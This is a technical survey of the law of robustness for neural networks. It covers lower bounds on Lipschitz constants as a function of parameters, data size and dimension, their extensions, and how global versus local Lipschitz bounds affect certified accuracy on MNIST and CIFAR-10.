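Better activations and tighter layers let a network use all the slope its Lipschitz bound allows, but the network may still have too few parameters to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound for models that fit noisy training labels very closely. If such a model has p parameters and n training points with d coordinates each, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

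√(nd / p)

up to logarithmic factors, in units where a typical input has length 1. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels at all, and at that size the bound is √d. Bringing it down to a constant takes about nd parameters. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values, the formula gives 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, 12 for one with a million and 1 for one with 154 million.

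### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. They conjectured that any network with k neurons that fits these labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/k). Earlier work had shown that about n/d neurons are enough to fit them. A network that small would then have a constant of about √d, and a constant that doesn't grow with d would take about one neuron per data point.

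One neuron per point is certainly enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly at right angles to one another, so the product xᵢ · x is 1 at the training point xᵢ and close to 0 at all the others. The unit

10 · ReLU(xᵢ · x − 0.9)

therefore outputs 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other training point. Multiplying each unit by its label and adding them up fits the whole dataset. No two units are active in the same place, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 10. The conjecture amounts to the claim that this crude method is close to the best possible.

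Bubeck and colleagues trained networks with n neurons and with 10n/d neurons and recorded the largest gradient at random points. It stayed roughly constant for the larger networks and grew in proportion to √d for the smaller ones. They proved the full result only in special cases, such as n close to d, and a weaker version for all sizes, in which an upper bound based on the spectral norm of the weight matrix replaces the Lipschitz constant.

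A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so √(n/k) and √(nd/p) are the same quantity. Bubeck and Sellke extended the bound from two layers to almost any model with p parameters, including deep networks, but they had to add an assumption about the size of the weights.

### What the theorem assumes

Let the labels lie between −1 and 1, and let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known. The theorem states that, with high probability over the training data, every model in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies

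Lipschitz constant ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd / p)

where C hides constants and logarithms. It rests on three assumptions.

The lower bound requires noisy labels, so the noise level σ² must be positive. If the labels had no noise and followed a smooth rule that a small model could express, that model would fit them perfectly and no lower bound would hold. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3% of labels of +1 or −1 are flipped at random, the best possible prediction for an image is 0.94 or −0.94, and σ² is 0.116. A model with a training error below 0.116 has partly memorised which labels are wrong.

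**Isoperimetry.** This property means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. For every L-Lipschitz function f and every t, the inputs must satisfy

probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more ≤ 2 · exp(−d·t² / (2c·L²))

With d = 3,072 and c = 1, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs from its average by 0.1 or more on at most about four inputs in ten million. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this concentration property. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. This matters for images because a smooth function can be near 1 on one class and near −1 on another, which puts it far from its average over all images.

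The law requires that the weights grow at most polynomially with n and d, and that a small change to them change the function only a little. Without some such limit, a single real number could encode an entire dataset in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of random labels on up to 2ᵈ/100 points. Its Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^1.5, so the network violates the law once n is much larger than d². Its activation function is too complicated for them to describe explicitly.

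### Why a smooth function almost never fits random labels

The proof starts with a single function f, chosen before the data are seen. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant 10 and an average of 0 or less, and the data are 1,000 points with coin-flip labels of +1 or −1, with d = 3,072 and c = 1. To fit the data, f has to be at least 1 above its average at every point labelled +1. By the isoperimetric inequality, the probability of this at any one point is at most about 4 in ten million. About 500 points are labelled +1, so the probability that f fits them all is at most about 10^(−3,180). If the average of f is positive, the same argument applies to the points labelled −1.

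A model class contains many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. By the union bound, the probability that any of N functions fits is at most N times the probability for one. If we round each of p parameters to one of 1,000 values, the class has 10^(3p) members, so a fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about 1,060. For functions with Lipschitz constant 1 instead of 10, the probability for a single function falls to about 10^(−333,000), and the model needs about 111,000 parameters. This is a roughly hundredfold increase because the exponent is proportional to 1/L². In general, N · exp(−nd/L²) is tiny unless log N, which is roughly p, reaches nd/L², so a fit is very unlikely unless L is at least roughly √(nd/p).

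Real training rarely produces an exact fit, so the full proof handles approximate ones. Write each label as y = g + z, where g is the expected label for that input and z is the noise. The training error is then

average of (y − f)² = average of z² + 2 · average of z·(g − f) + average of (g − f)²

The average of z² is close to σ², the average of z·g is close to 0, and the last term is never negative. An error below σ² − ε therefore requires the average of z·f to be at least about ε/2, which means the model's outputs must correlate with the noise.

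A smooth function is very unlikely to reach this correlation. By isoperimetry, f differs from its average by only about L/√d at a typical point, and that average contributes almost nothing because the noise averages out. The remaining correlation is typically of size σL/√(nd). The probability that it reaches ε is about exp(−ε²nd/(σ²L²)), and the union bound over the p-parameter family then gives the theorem.

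The union bound also covers pruned networks. If only s of the p weights are non-zero, s replaces p, apart from a factor logarithmic in p. A small network made by compressing a huge robust one is therefore still subject to the law, unless the original was exponentially large. For networks of depth D, the argument gives a lower bound of √(nd/(Dp)) on the Lipschitz constant. The factor D would favour depth over width, but it nearly disappears if the layer-wise norm bound grows only polynomially. In a 1-Lipschitz network that bound is at most 1, so the law gives no reason to expect depth to help beyond the parameters it adds.

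### A smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters

The bound is close to the best possible, because a simple function achieves it:

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · g(‖x − xᵢ‖)

Let f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖), where xᵢ and yᵢ are the training points and labels, and g is a smooth bump that equals 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so each bump is 0 at all the other training points, and f fits every label with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't depend on n or d. Specifying f takes n(d + 1) numbers, because each point has d coordinates and one label.

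A smaller model can still fit the data if f is steeper. Projecting every input from 3,072 dimensions onto a fixed 48-dimensional subspace shrinks distances by a factor of about 8. The bumps then have to be 8 times narrower, which makes f 8 times steeper, but f needs only 1/64 as many parameters. This matches the √(nd/p) scaling. The construction works for any p between roughly n (up to logarithmic factors) and nd.

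The bump function essentially stores the training set as a lookup table. It shows that nd parameters can be enough to represent a smooth fit, but gradient descent on a real architecture may need more.

### Predictions for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. Their main difficulty is choosing the dimension, since images fill only a small part of pixel space. They hope that the law holds with an effective dimension in place of the pixel count, and they prove this for some curved surfaces. The table shows how much the prediction depends on the dimension used.

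| Dataset | Training images | Dimension | Images × dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, every pixel | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million |
| MNIST, effective dimension | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million |
| Full ImageNet, a hundredth of the pixel values | 14 million | about 2,000 | 28 billion |
| Full ImageNet, a published estimate | 14 million | about 40 | 560 million |
| Standard ImageNet benchmark, the same estimate | 1.2 million | about 40 | 48 million |

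Bubeck and Sellke predict that a smooth, accurate model of MNIST needs 1 to 10 million parameters. They compare this with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who trained networks of increasing size against adversarial attacks. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% (chance) to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that their law is far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which by their estimate gives on the order of 10,000 parameters.

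The jump on MNIST occurred at about three times the 60,000 parameters that the classical rule gives and about a fifth of the law's lowest prediction, so it does not clearly support either. Only the slow improvement up to 3 million parameters favours the law.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" predicts that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with the 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The paper raises the possibility that robust ImageNet models didn't exist yet because networks were too small. But one of the two studies it cites for the dimension of MNIST also estimates a dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which lowers the prediction to 560 million parameters. Training on the standard ImageNet benchmark instead of the full dataset lowers it again by more than a factor of ten. By those figures, the robust networks of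 2021 were already large enough.

A small effective dimension is also plausible for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert found that 16 of its 3,072 principal components account for 72% of the variance, so at least one accounts for 4.5% or more, over a hundred times an equal share. Position along that component is a 1-Lipschitz function, and it varies much more than isoperimetry with c near 1 allows. Isoperimetry can hold only if d/c, which acts as the effective dimension, is at most about 90. The predicted size then falls from 154 million to at most 4.5 million parameters, unless the images form a mixture of much tighter clusters. Bubeck and Sellke warn that a smaller surface has the opposite effect, behaving as if it had more dimensions. A sphere of radius 0.5 counts as having four times its real dimension.

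The unknown constants are an even bigger problem for anyone who wants a number. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with every constant written out but not optimised, in which the lower bound is

(ε / 512) · √(nd / (c·Q))

where Q is at least 3.9 times the number of parameters. Put in 50,000 images, d = 3,072, c = 1 and ε = 1, the largest value it can take. The bound then exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. The true constants are probably much better, but what the theorem establishes is how the requirement scales with n, d and p. A match with MNIST to within a factor of ten is no real test of it.

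### Classification and smaller radii

The theorem uses squared error, while a classifier only has to rank the right class first. For two classes, the result extends to classifiers fairly easily. Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant L scores every training image on the correct side of zero by at least M. Dividing its score by M and clipping the result to [−1, 1] fits the ±1 labels exactly, with a Lipschitz constant of at most L/M. The theorem's lower bound then applies to L/M, so the certified radius of the worst training image, M/L, is at most of order √(p/(nd))/σ.

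The law requires about nd parameters only for the largest possible radius, and smaller radii need far fewer. The distances between classes that Huster and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 allow an l2 radius of about 2.29 on most images. The usual certified radius of 36/255 is 16 times smaller. Since the required p grows with the square of the radius, a fit at 36/255 needs about 260 times fewer parameters than the smoothest fit. Even counting all 3,072 dimensions, that is about 600,000 parameters instead of 154 million, though constants could move the figure a long way in either direction. The law is therefore a poor explanation for the accuracy that certified networks lose at small radii.

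### A model does not have to memorise noise

The law applies only to models that fit below the noise level, and accuracy on new images doesn't require that. A model that stops at the noise level, having learned the true pattern but none of the wrong labels, can be small, smooth and as accurate as any model. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that early stopping could avoid the need for large models, and they count Rice and colleagues' result on early stopping as confirmation. That result is at least consistent with the law, although training for longer can also damage robustness in other ways.

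The law also gives a bound on overfitting. For L-Lipschitz models with p parameters, the gap between training and test error is at most of order L · √(p/(nd)), as long as the data come from few enough clusters. A smooth model with far fewer than nd parameters therefore has nearly the same error on new data as on its training data. If a Lipschitz-constrained network fails to fit its training set, part of what it misses may be noise that it is better not to fit, but the law doesn't determine how much is noise and how much is signal that the network is too small to represent.

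A model can also fit noisy labels without being fragile near most images. For example, a function could follow the true pattern everywhere except for a narrow spike around each mislabelled training image. Its global Lipschitz constant would be very large, but an attacker could exploit the spikes only near those few images. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient, so the law has to be about the steepest slope. Whether a similar law holds for smoothness near the data alone is a separate question.

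Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge further differences between their theorem and the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on test images under l-infinity attacks, while the theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm. Under the theorem's assumptions, a smooth fit to noisy data needs a large p, but the theorem does not guarantee that a large model is robust.

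### Dropping the assumptions about data and weights

Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption and prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order ε · √(n/p) for inputs from any distribution on the unit ball, in any of the usual norms. The proof follows the same steps but replaces the isoperimetric inequality with the fact that an L-Lipschitz function can't vary by more than 2L over the ball. The factor d disappears because this limit doesn't shrink as the dimension grows.

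They infer that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and point out that models with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. But a weaker lower bound is not evidence that small models suffice. The bound is weaker because it has to hold for every distribution, including easy ones, and data that satisfy isoperimetry still require nd parameters. The result does show that the factor d comes from the geometry of the data, so it can be absent when that geometry is different.

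Their other bound, which holds for models of any size, is that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order ε · n^(1/d). When the unit ball contains enough noisy points, some with different labels must be close together. Wu and colleagues conclude that big data can hurt robustness, and suggest using less data or padding the inputs with extra coordinates. For realistic datasets the effect is negligible. With 50,000 images and an effective dimension of only 28, the factor n^(1/d) is 1.5. The bound, like the law, also applies only to models that memorise noise, so it gives no reason to expect more data to hurt a model that ignores the wrong labels.

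Wu and colleagues also say their result confirms the two-layer conjecture for weights of polynomial size. Their bound uses the number of parameters p in place of the conjecture's number of neurons k. Since p is about kd, their bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

The conjecture for weights of any size stayed open until *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it for ReLU and all other piecewise linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs covered the space of weights with a finite grid, which is impossible when the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo covers the space of functions instead. Each ReLU bends the function along a hyperplane, and at a typical point of that hyperplane no other unit bends. Once the network is in a standard form, the slope at such a point jumps by exactly that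 unit's coefficient. An L-Lipschitz function has slopes between −L and L in every direction, so no jump, and therefore no coefficient, can exceed 2L in size. The function therefore has an equivalent description with bounded coefficients, which a finite grid can cover, however large the original weights were. Smooth activations have no such kinks, and for them the conjecture remains open except in special cases such as very narrow networks.

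Peter relaxes the remaining conditions one at a time. The same rate holds for data with heavier tails than a Gaussian's, if p isn't too large compared with n, and for inputs that form a Markov chain instead of being independent. For mixtures whose components concentrate to different degrees, the average of their constants c can replace the worst one.

### Several classes and classification losses

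Image classifiers have one output per class and usually train on cross-entropy, so the original theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) proved a version for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and the common classification losses. Peter reports that their l2 bound for K outputs is weaker than the scalar bound by a factor of K, and that for regression it requires a number of samples that grows as K³ (K³ is a billion for ImageNet's thousand classes).

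For the squared loss, Peter reduces the factor K to √K and removes K from the condition on the sample size. If the separate constants of all outputs are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, the lower bound on that total does not depend on K. Peter also removes the remaining √K for noise that is independent of the input. With ten classes, the factor √K is about 3, so the number of outputs matters much less than the uncertainty about d.

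*The Price of Robustness* (2026) studies classifiers directly and concludes that they need on the order of nd parameters to combine low training error with high "co-stability", a measure of how confident and stable their predictions are on average. In Peter's summary, the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary replaces the Lipschitz constant. If a classifier fits every training label and comes from a finite class whose size has logarithm p, with p at least n, this distance is at most of order p/(n√d). A few narrow spikes hardly affect this average distance, so it is closer than the steepest slope to what certified accuracy measures.

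### When adding parameters does not help

Some models stay steep no matter how large they are. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, studied two simplified kinds of two-layer network. In a random features model, the hidden weights keep their random starting values and training changes only the output weights. In the neural tangent regime, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Dohmatob measures steepness by the square root of the average squared gradient instead of the Lipschitz constant, because a large Lipschitz constant is uninformative if the function is steep only where data almost never fall.

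For models that memorise noisy labels, the lower bounds on this average slope are as follows, where k is the number of hidden neurons:

| Model | Setting | Average slope at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| Random features or neural tangent, infinite width | d larger than n | √n |
| Random features, finite width | k in proportion to d | √n |
| Neural tangent, finite width | k in proportion to d | √(n/k) |

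All three hold up to logarithmic factors, and the smallest-norm solution that fits the data achieves them in suitable regimes. An infinitely wide random features model has unlimited parameters, so the universal law does not constrain it, but its average slope is still at least about √n. Peter describes a similar later result by Bombari and colleagues. In their setting, random features remained non-robust at every size, whereas neural tangent models with even activations, such as the absolute value, reached the law's rate once p was of order nd.

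These bounds are consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's remark that the average squared gradient can be exponentially small. A general function can fit a point with a narrow spike, but the linearised models can't make such spikes, so they have to be steep almost everywhere. We can therefore infer little from these results about fully trained networks, which can move their kinks to where the fit requires them. The results do show that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how smooth a fit can be, because it also matters which functions training can reach.

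### The link to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust accuracy on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up that question for the squared loss. Their starting point is a short argument about any L-Lipschitz model with training error at most σ² − ε. An attacker who moves an input by at most ρ can change the output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)². The error on new data can't be lower than σ², whether or not anyone attacks. Subtracting gives

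test error under attack − training error under attack ≥ σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, ε = 0.09 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.45², or about 0.05. A model that memorises noise smoothly is robust on the training set, but that robustness can't carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues measured much larger gaps on CIFAR-10, so label noise is unlikely to be the main cause of those gaps.

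More and colleagues then combine this gap with bounds on how well Lipschitz functions can fit random signs. Over the whole class of Lipschitz functions, they again get a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues. If they restrict the class to functions whose loss under attack is small, the bound also depends on the attack radius ρ and on √(r/n), where r limits the average squared loss under attack. Ignoring constants, it becomes

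L ≥ (ε − n^(−1/d) − √(r/n)) / (ρ · √(σ² − ε) + D · n^(−1/d) + further terms in ρ)

where D is the diameter of the input space.

The bound is informative only if the numerator is positive, and for images it probably isn't. With n = 50,000 and an effective dimension of 28, n^(−1/d) is 0.68. The exact formula multiplies this by a constant that depends on d, which More and colleagues don't give, and ε can't exceed 1. Their bound also doesn't contain the number of parameters p, because it covers all Lipschitz functions at once. They note that p would enter only through a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The bound therefore doesn't yet show how large a network must be to stay robust on unseen images.

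## Why a global Lipschitz bound costs more than smoothness near the data

Suppose one class is a point at −1 on a line, the other is a point at +1, and an attacker can move either point by up to 0.5. The score 1000x, capped at −1 and 1, classifies both points correctly under every attack. It is flat within 0.5 of each point, so its local Lipschitz constant there is 0. Its global constant is 1,000 because its slope is 1,000 near 0. When the sign of a single score gives the class, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant. The global constant therefore gives a certified radius of only 0.001, although both points are safe against moves of up to 0.5.

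Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, give an example that holds in any number of dimensions. A function that jumps from one label to the other at the hyperplane halfway between two points has no finite global Lipschitz constant, but its local constant around each point is 0 out to half the distance between the two points. Likewise, a nearest-neighbour classifier has a local constant of 0 around every training image, out to half the smallest distance between images with different labels. They conclude that smoothness should be measured only near the data.

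Their main evidence is a count of the training pairs that rule out a given global constant, assuming that the network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in l-infinity, so an output that rises from 0 to 1 between them must have a slope of at least 4.7 somewhere. This fits their remark that training error can reach zero only if the constant exceeds about 4. But a classifier doesn't need outputs of 0 and 1, and dividing all its scores by 4.7 changes no prediction. On the line, the score x has a global constant of 1 and certifies both points at radius 1, the largest radius possible.

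A global Lipschitz bound could still reduce accuracy for any of three reasons. There may be no globally smooth classifier as accurate as the best locally smooth one. If one exists, it may need a larger network, or the layer-wise bound may exclude it.

### Whether a globally smooth classifier exists

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, which introduced GloRo, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove that if a two-class score f certifies every point of a finite set S at radius ε using its local Lipschitz constants, then some score g makes the same predictions on S and certifies every point of S at the same radius using its global Lipschitz constant.

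The proof starts from the fact that two points of S with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, since an input within ε of both would need two labels. Each point of S is then assigned a cell containing the inputs closest to it. The walls between cells with different labels form the decision boundary. Let g(x) be the distance from x to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

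The global Lipschitz constant of g is 1, because moving x by some distance changes its distance to the walls by at most that much. Every point of S is more than ε from every wall. A point z on a wall is equally far from the two points of S closest to it, which have different labels and are more than 2ε apart. So z is more than ε from both, and at least as far from the rest of S. For the two classes on the line, the only wall is at 0 and g(x) = x.

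The set S need not be finite, since the distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues is also globally smooth. But the theorem doesn't constrain how g classifies inputs outside S. If S contained only training images, g would label new images like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which generalises poorly on photographs. The theorem shows only that, on a given dataset, global certificates can reach any accuracy that local ones can. Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find a network like g, and that the estimate of its global Lipschitz constant may be too loose to certify it.

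### Keeping the boundary and changing the slope

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that a Lipschitz limit does not restrict which decision boundaries a classifier can have. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, so accuracy and resistance to attacks do not change.

This argument covers accuracy but not certification. Dividing the steep step on the line by 1,000 gives a global constant of 1, but the scores at −1 and +1 shrink to 0.001, so the certified radius is still 0.001. A larger certified radius requires a different function with the same boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that one exists for any two-class classifier whose classes occupy closed sets. The signed distance to the boundary is such a function.

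A 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-100 with random labels also learned to classify 99.96% of the images correctly. This accuracy was measured without an attack, so it shows that the network can represent a very complicated boundary but not that its margins are large.

Béthune and colleagues attribute part of these networks' reputation for low accuracy to the training loss. Standard software sets the loss temperature to 1 by default, which is high enough that training keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient. In one of their toy examples, each class has a large cluster with 90% of its points and a small one with 10%. The trained network treats the small clusters as noise when the temperature is high but fits them when it is low. After they tuned the loss, a 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, settings that raised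 clean accuracy lowered robustness, so this result does not show that the network was also robust.

The fact that ordinary networks have large global Lipschitz constants is also weak evidence that accuracy requires them. Béthune and colleagues prove that if cross-entropy training drives the loss to zero, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

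### Whether it needs a larger network

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness gives a lower bound only on a function's steepest slope, since a function can fit the data with a tiny average squared gradient.

A small network can do this. Take 50,000 random points on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions with labels of −1 or +1. Fitting them smoothly with one ReLU per point takes about 154 million parameters. Instead, let each ReLU fit 16 points with the same label, and choose its weight vector w so that w · x = 1 at all of them. The points are almost at right angles to one another, so w is close to their sum and has length about 4. The unit

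2 · ReLU(w · x − 0.5)

outputs 1 at its 16 points. At a random point on the sphere, w · x has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the unit is on with a probability of about two in a trillion. The network needs 3,125 units and about 9.6 million parameters, and its average squared gradient is below one in a million. But its slope at every training point is about 8.

The smooth fit therefore uses its extra parameters to limit the worst slope. The example does not show that smoothness near the data takes few parameters, because the small network is flat almost everywhere except at the training points.

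Robustness at the training points can by itself require a lot of capacity. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove that a model class that can robustly fit any n samples must have a VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) of at least order nd. Without the robustness requirement, n parameters and a VC dimension of order n log n are enough.

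A pair of training points shows how the factor d can arise in l2. Let y be any list of d signs, and let the training points be y, with label +1, and −y, with label −1. Half the distance between them is √d. Let eⱼ be the point whose j-th coordinate is 1 and whose other coordinates are 0. This point is at distance √(d − 1) from y if the j-th sign of y is +1, and from −y if that sign is −1. A network that is robust at a radius slightly above √(d − 1) must therefore give eⱼ the j-th sign of y as its label. The two training points thus fix the labels of all d points eⱼ, and different choices of y produce every possible labelling of them.

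This argument works only when the balls almost touch. For CIFAR images, the radius must be more than 99.98% of half the distance between the two points. The argument also bounds the VC dimension, not the number of parameters. The VC dimension of a ReLU network can grow with the square of its parameter count, so, as *The Cost of Robustness* explains, the result implies a lower bound of only about √(nd) parameters, or 12,400 for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

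*The Cost of Robustness* gives bounds for smaller radii. The network must give the correct output throughout a ball around each of N training points, and its slope between the balls is unrestricted. Let ρ be the radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the results are:

- When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), robustness takes no more parameters than an ordinary fit.
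- When ρ is above 1/(5√d), N · d² · ρ⁴ parameters are enough.
- At any ρ, some datasets require at least ρ² · min(N, d) · d parameters, because the first hidden layer must have about ρ² · min(N, d) units.

On CIFAR-10, most images allow an l2 radius of about 2.29, so the usual radius of 36/255 gives a ρ of about 0.06. The formulas then give between roughly 40,000 and 7 million parameters. The closest pair of images is closer together than is typical, which would raise both figures. For a globally smooth fit at the same radius, the law of robustness suggests about 600,000 parameters. This is within the range above, so these results do not show that a network needs fewer parameters to be smooth only near the data than to be smooth everywhere.

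### Training with local bounds

Leino and colleagues expected training with a global layer-wise bound to make a network about equally steep everywhere, so that its local and global Lipschitz constants would be similar. This happened only in part. For their CIFAR-10 network, the layer-wise bound was 15.8, the steepest slope a search found anywhere was 11.0, and the steepest slope found near each image averaged 3.7. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 12.5, 5.9 and 0.8. These layer-wise bounds are much tighter than those for ordinary networks, which exceeded ten million. But the certificate for a typical image still uses a constant 4 to 16 times larger than the steepest slope found near it. The searches can miss steeper slopes, so the true ratios may be smaller.

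Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, trained networks using a Lipschitz bound computed for each image. Like Avant and Morgansen's bound for networks that are already trained, it leaves out ReLUs that stay off throughout the ball around the image and multiplies the spectral norms of the reduced weight matrices. To make more units constant within the ball, Huang and colleagues capped each ReLU at a learned ceiling, so that a unit is also constant when its input stays above the ceiling. They also added a penalty that pushes units to stay either off or at the ceiling.

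Their toy example has the weight matrices diag(3, 2, 1), diag(3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and caps each hidden unit's output at 1. The global bound is 3 · 3 · √3, or about 15.6. For the input (1, −1, 0) and a radius of 0.1, the first unit in each hidden layer stays at 1 and the second stays at 0. Only the third can vary, so the local bound is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1.

The table compares this method with GloRo, which uses a global bound. Both use the same loss and the same ReLU architecture. The l2 radius is 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

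| Dataset and network | Clean, global bound | Clean, local bound | Certified, global bound | Certified, local bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 convolutional and 3 dense layers | 92.9% | 96.3% | 50.1% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional and 3 dense layers | 73.2% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 70.7% | 76.4% | 49.3% | 51.3% |

The local bound raises both clean and robust accuracy in every row, but on CIFAR-10 most of the gain is in clean accuracy. With a global bound, training also has to reduce slopes that don't matter for any image, and this lowers clean accuracy. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the local method also changes the activation function and adds a penalty.

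Changing the activation makes a bigger difference. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, GloRo with a global bound reaches 49.3% certified accuracy with ReLUs and 58.4% with MaxMin. The MaxMin result is higher than the 54.3% of Huang and colleagues' best ReLU network, which uses a local bound. Adding local bounds to a MaxMin network raises certified accuracy to 60.7%, but a globally bounded network with orthogonal Cayley layers and MaxMin reaches 59.2%. Much of the apparent loss in accuracy from a global bound therefore comes from combining it with ReLUs and layers whose Lipschitz bounds are loose.

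Activations also complicate Leino and colleagues' claim that global bounds outperform local ones. On CIFAR-10, GloRo's certified accuracy was seven points higher than that of BCP, an earlier method that uses some local information, but GloRo's network had MaxMin activations and BCP's had ReLUs. When Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with ReLUs, BCP was ahead, 51.3% to 49.3%.

The local bound helps much less if training does not use it. Applying it to a finished BCP network raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%, while a network trained with the local bound reached 54.3%. The local bound also takes more computation, because each image needs its own spectral norms. One layer of the CIFAR-10 network needed an average of 137 power iterations per image. Huang and colleagues avoid most of this work by first applying the global bound, which certifies 51.0% of the test images.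 They then discard the 35.2% that the network misclassifies under a PGD attack, so only the remaining 13.8% need a local bound.

The training procedure saves the power iteration's vectors for every image and layer, so two iterations per step are enough. When the two iterations started from random vectors instead, the trained network had a certified accuracy of 0.5%, although it classified 69.0% of the images correctly under PGD attack. The norms estimated during training were too small, so the true bound was never enforced.

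### What layer-wise bounds exclude in l-infinity

In l-infinity, the usual way of enforcing a global Lipschitz bound can shrink the certified radius by a factor of d, the input dimension. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) study inputs whose d values are all 0 or 1. Any two different inputs of this kind are exactly 1 apart in l-infinity, so for any labelling there is a 1-Lipschitz classifier that certifies every input at radius 1/2. The usual method enforces the bound by requiring every weight matrix to have an l-infinity norm of at most 1 and every activation to act on one unit at a time with slope at most 1. For some simple labellings, no network built this way can certify every input at a radius above 1/(2d).

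The logical OR is one of these labellings. Take the all-zero input, with label 0, and the d inputs that contain a single 1, with label 1. For any unit, add up how much its value changes between the all-zero input and each of the other d inputs:

1. In the first layer, this total is the sum of the absolute weights in the unit's row, which is at most 1.
2. The activation cannot increase any of the d changes, so the total stays at most 1.
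3. Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, so its total is also at most 1. The same holds for every later layer.

The total for the difference between the two class scores is therefore at most 2. If every input has margin m, this difference must change by at least 2m between the all-zero input and each of the d others, so 2m · d ≤ 2 and m is at most 1/d. The l-infinity certificate at constant 1 is half the margin, or at most 1/(2d). For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that is 0.0006, while a 1-Lipschitz function can reach 0.5.

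Neither width, depth nor the choice of activation changes this result, so activations that preserve the gradient norm are not enough here. The reason is specific to l-infinity. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

with absolute values as its activation. In l2, weights of 1/√2 in both layers give this function a norm product of 1. In l-infinity, the norm product is 2.

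MaxMin escapes the limit because each of its outputs depends on two units, but it can only compare values in pairs. Finding the largest of d values therefore takes about log₂ d rounds, or 12 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. Zhang and colleagues prove that a four-layer MaxMin network of any width has a worst-case error of at least 0.4987 when it approximates the maximum of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Such a network can barely improve on a constant output of 0.5, which has a worst-case error of 0.5. Some functions of d zeros and ones require a depth proportional to d. These results are compatible with the approximation theorem of Anil and colleagues, which allows the depth to grow. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier l-infinity experiments used at most four layers, because deep MaxMin networks are hard to train.

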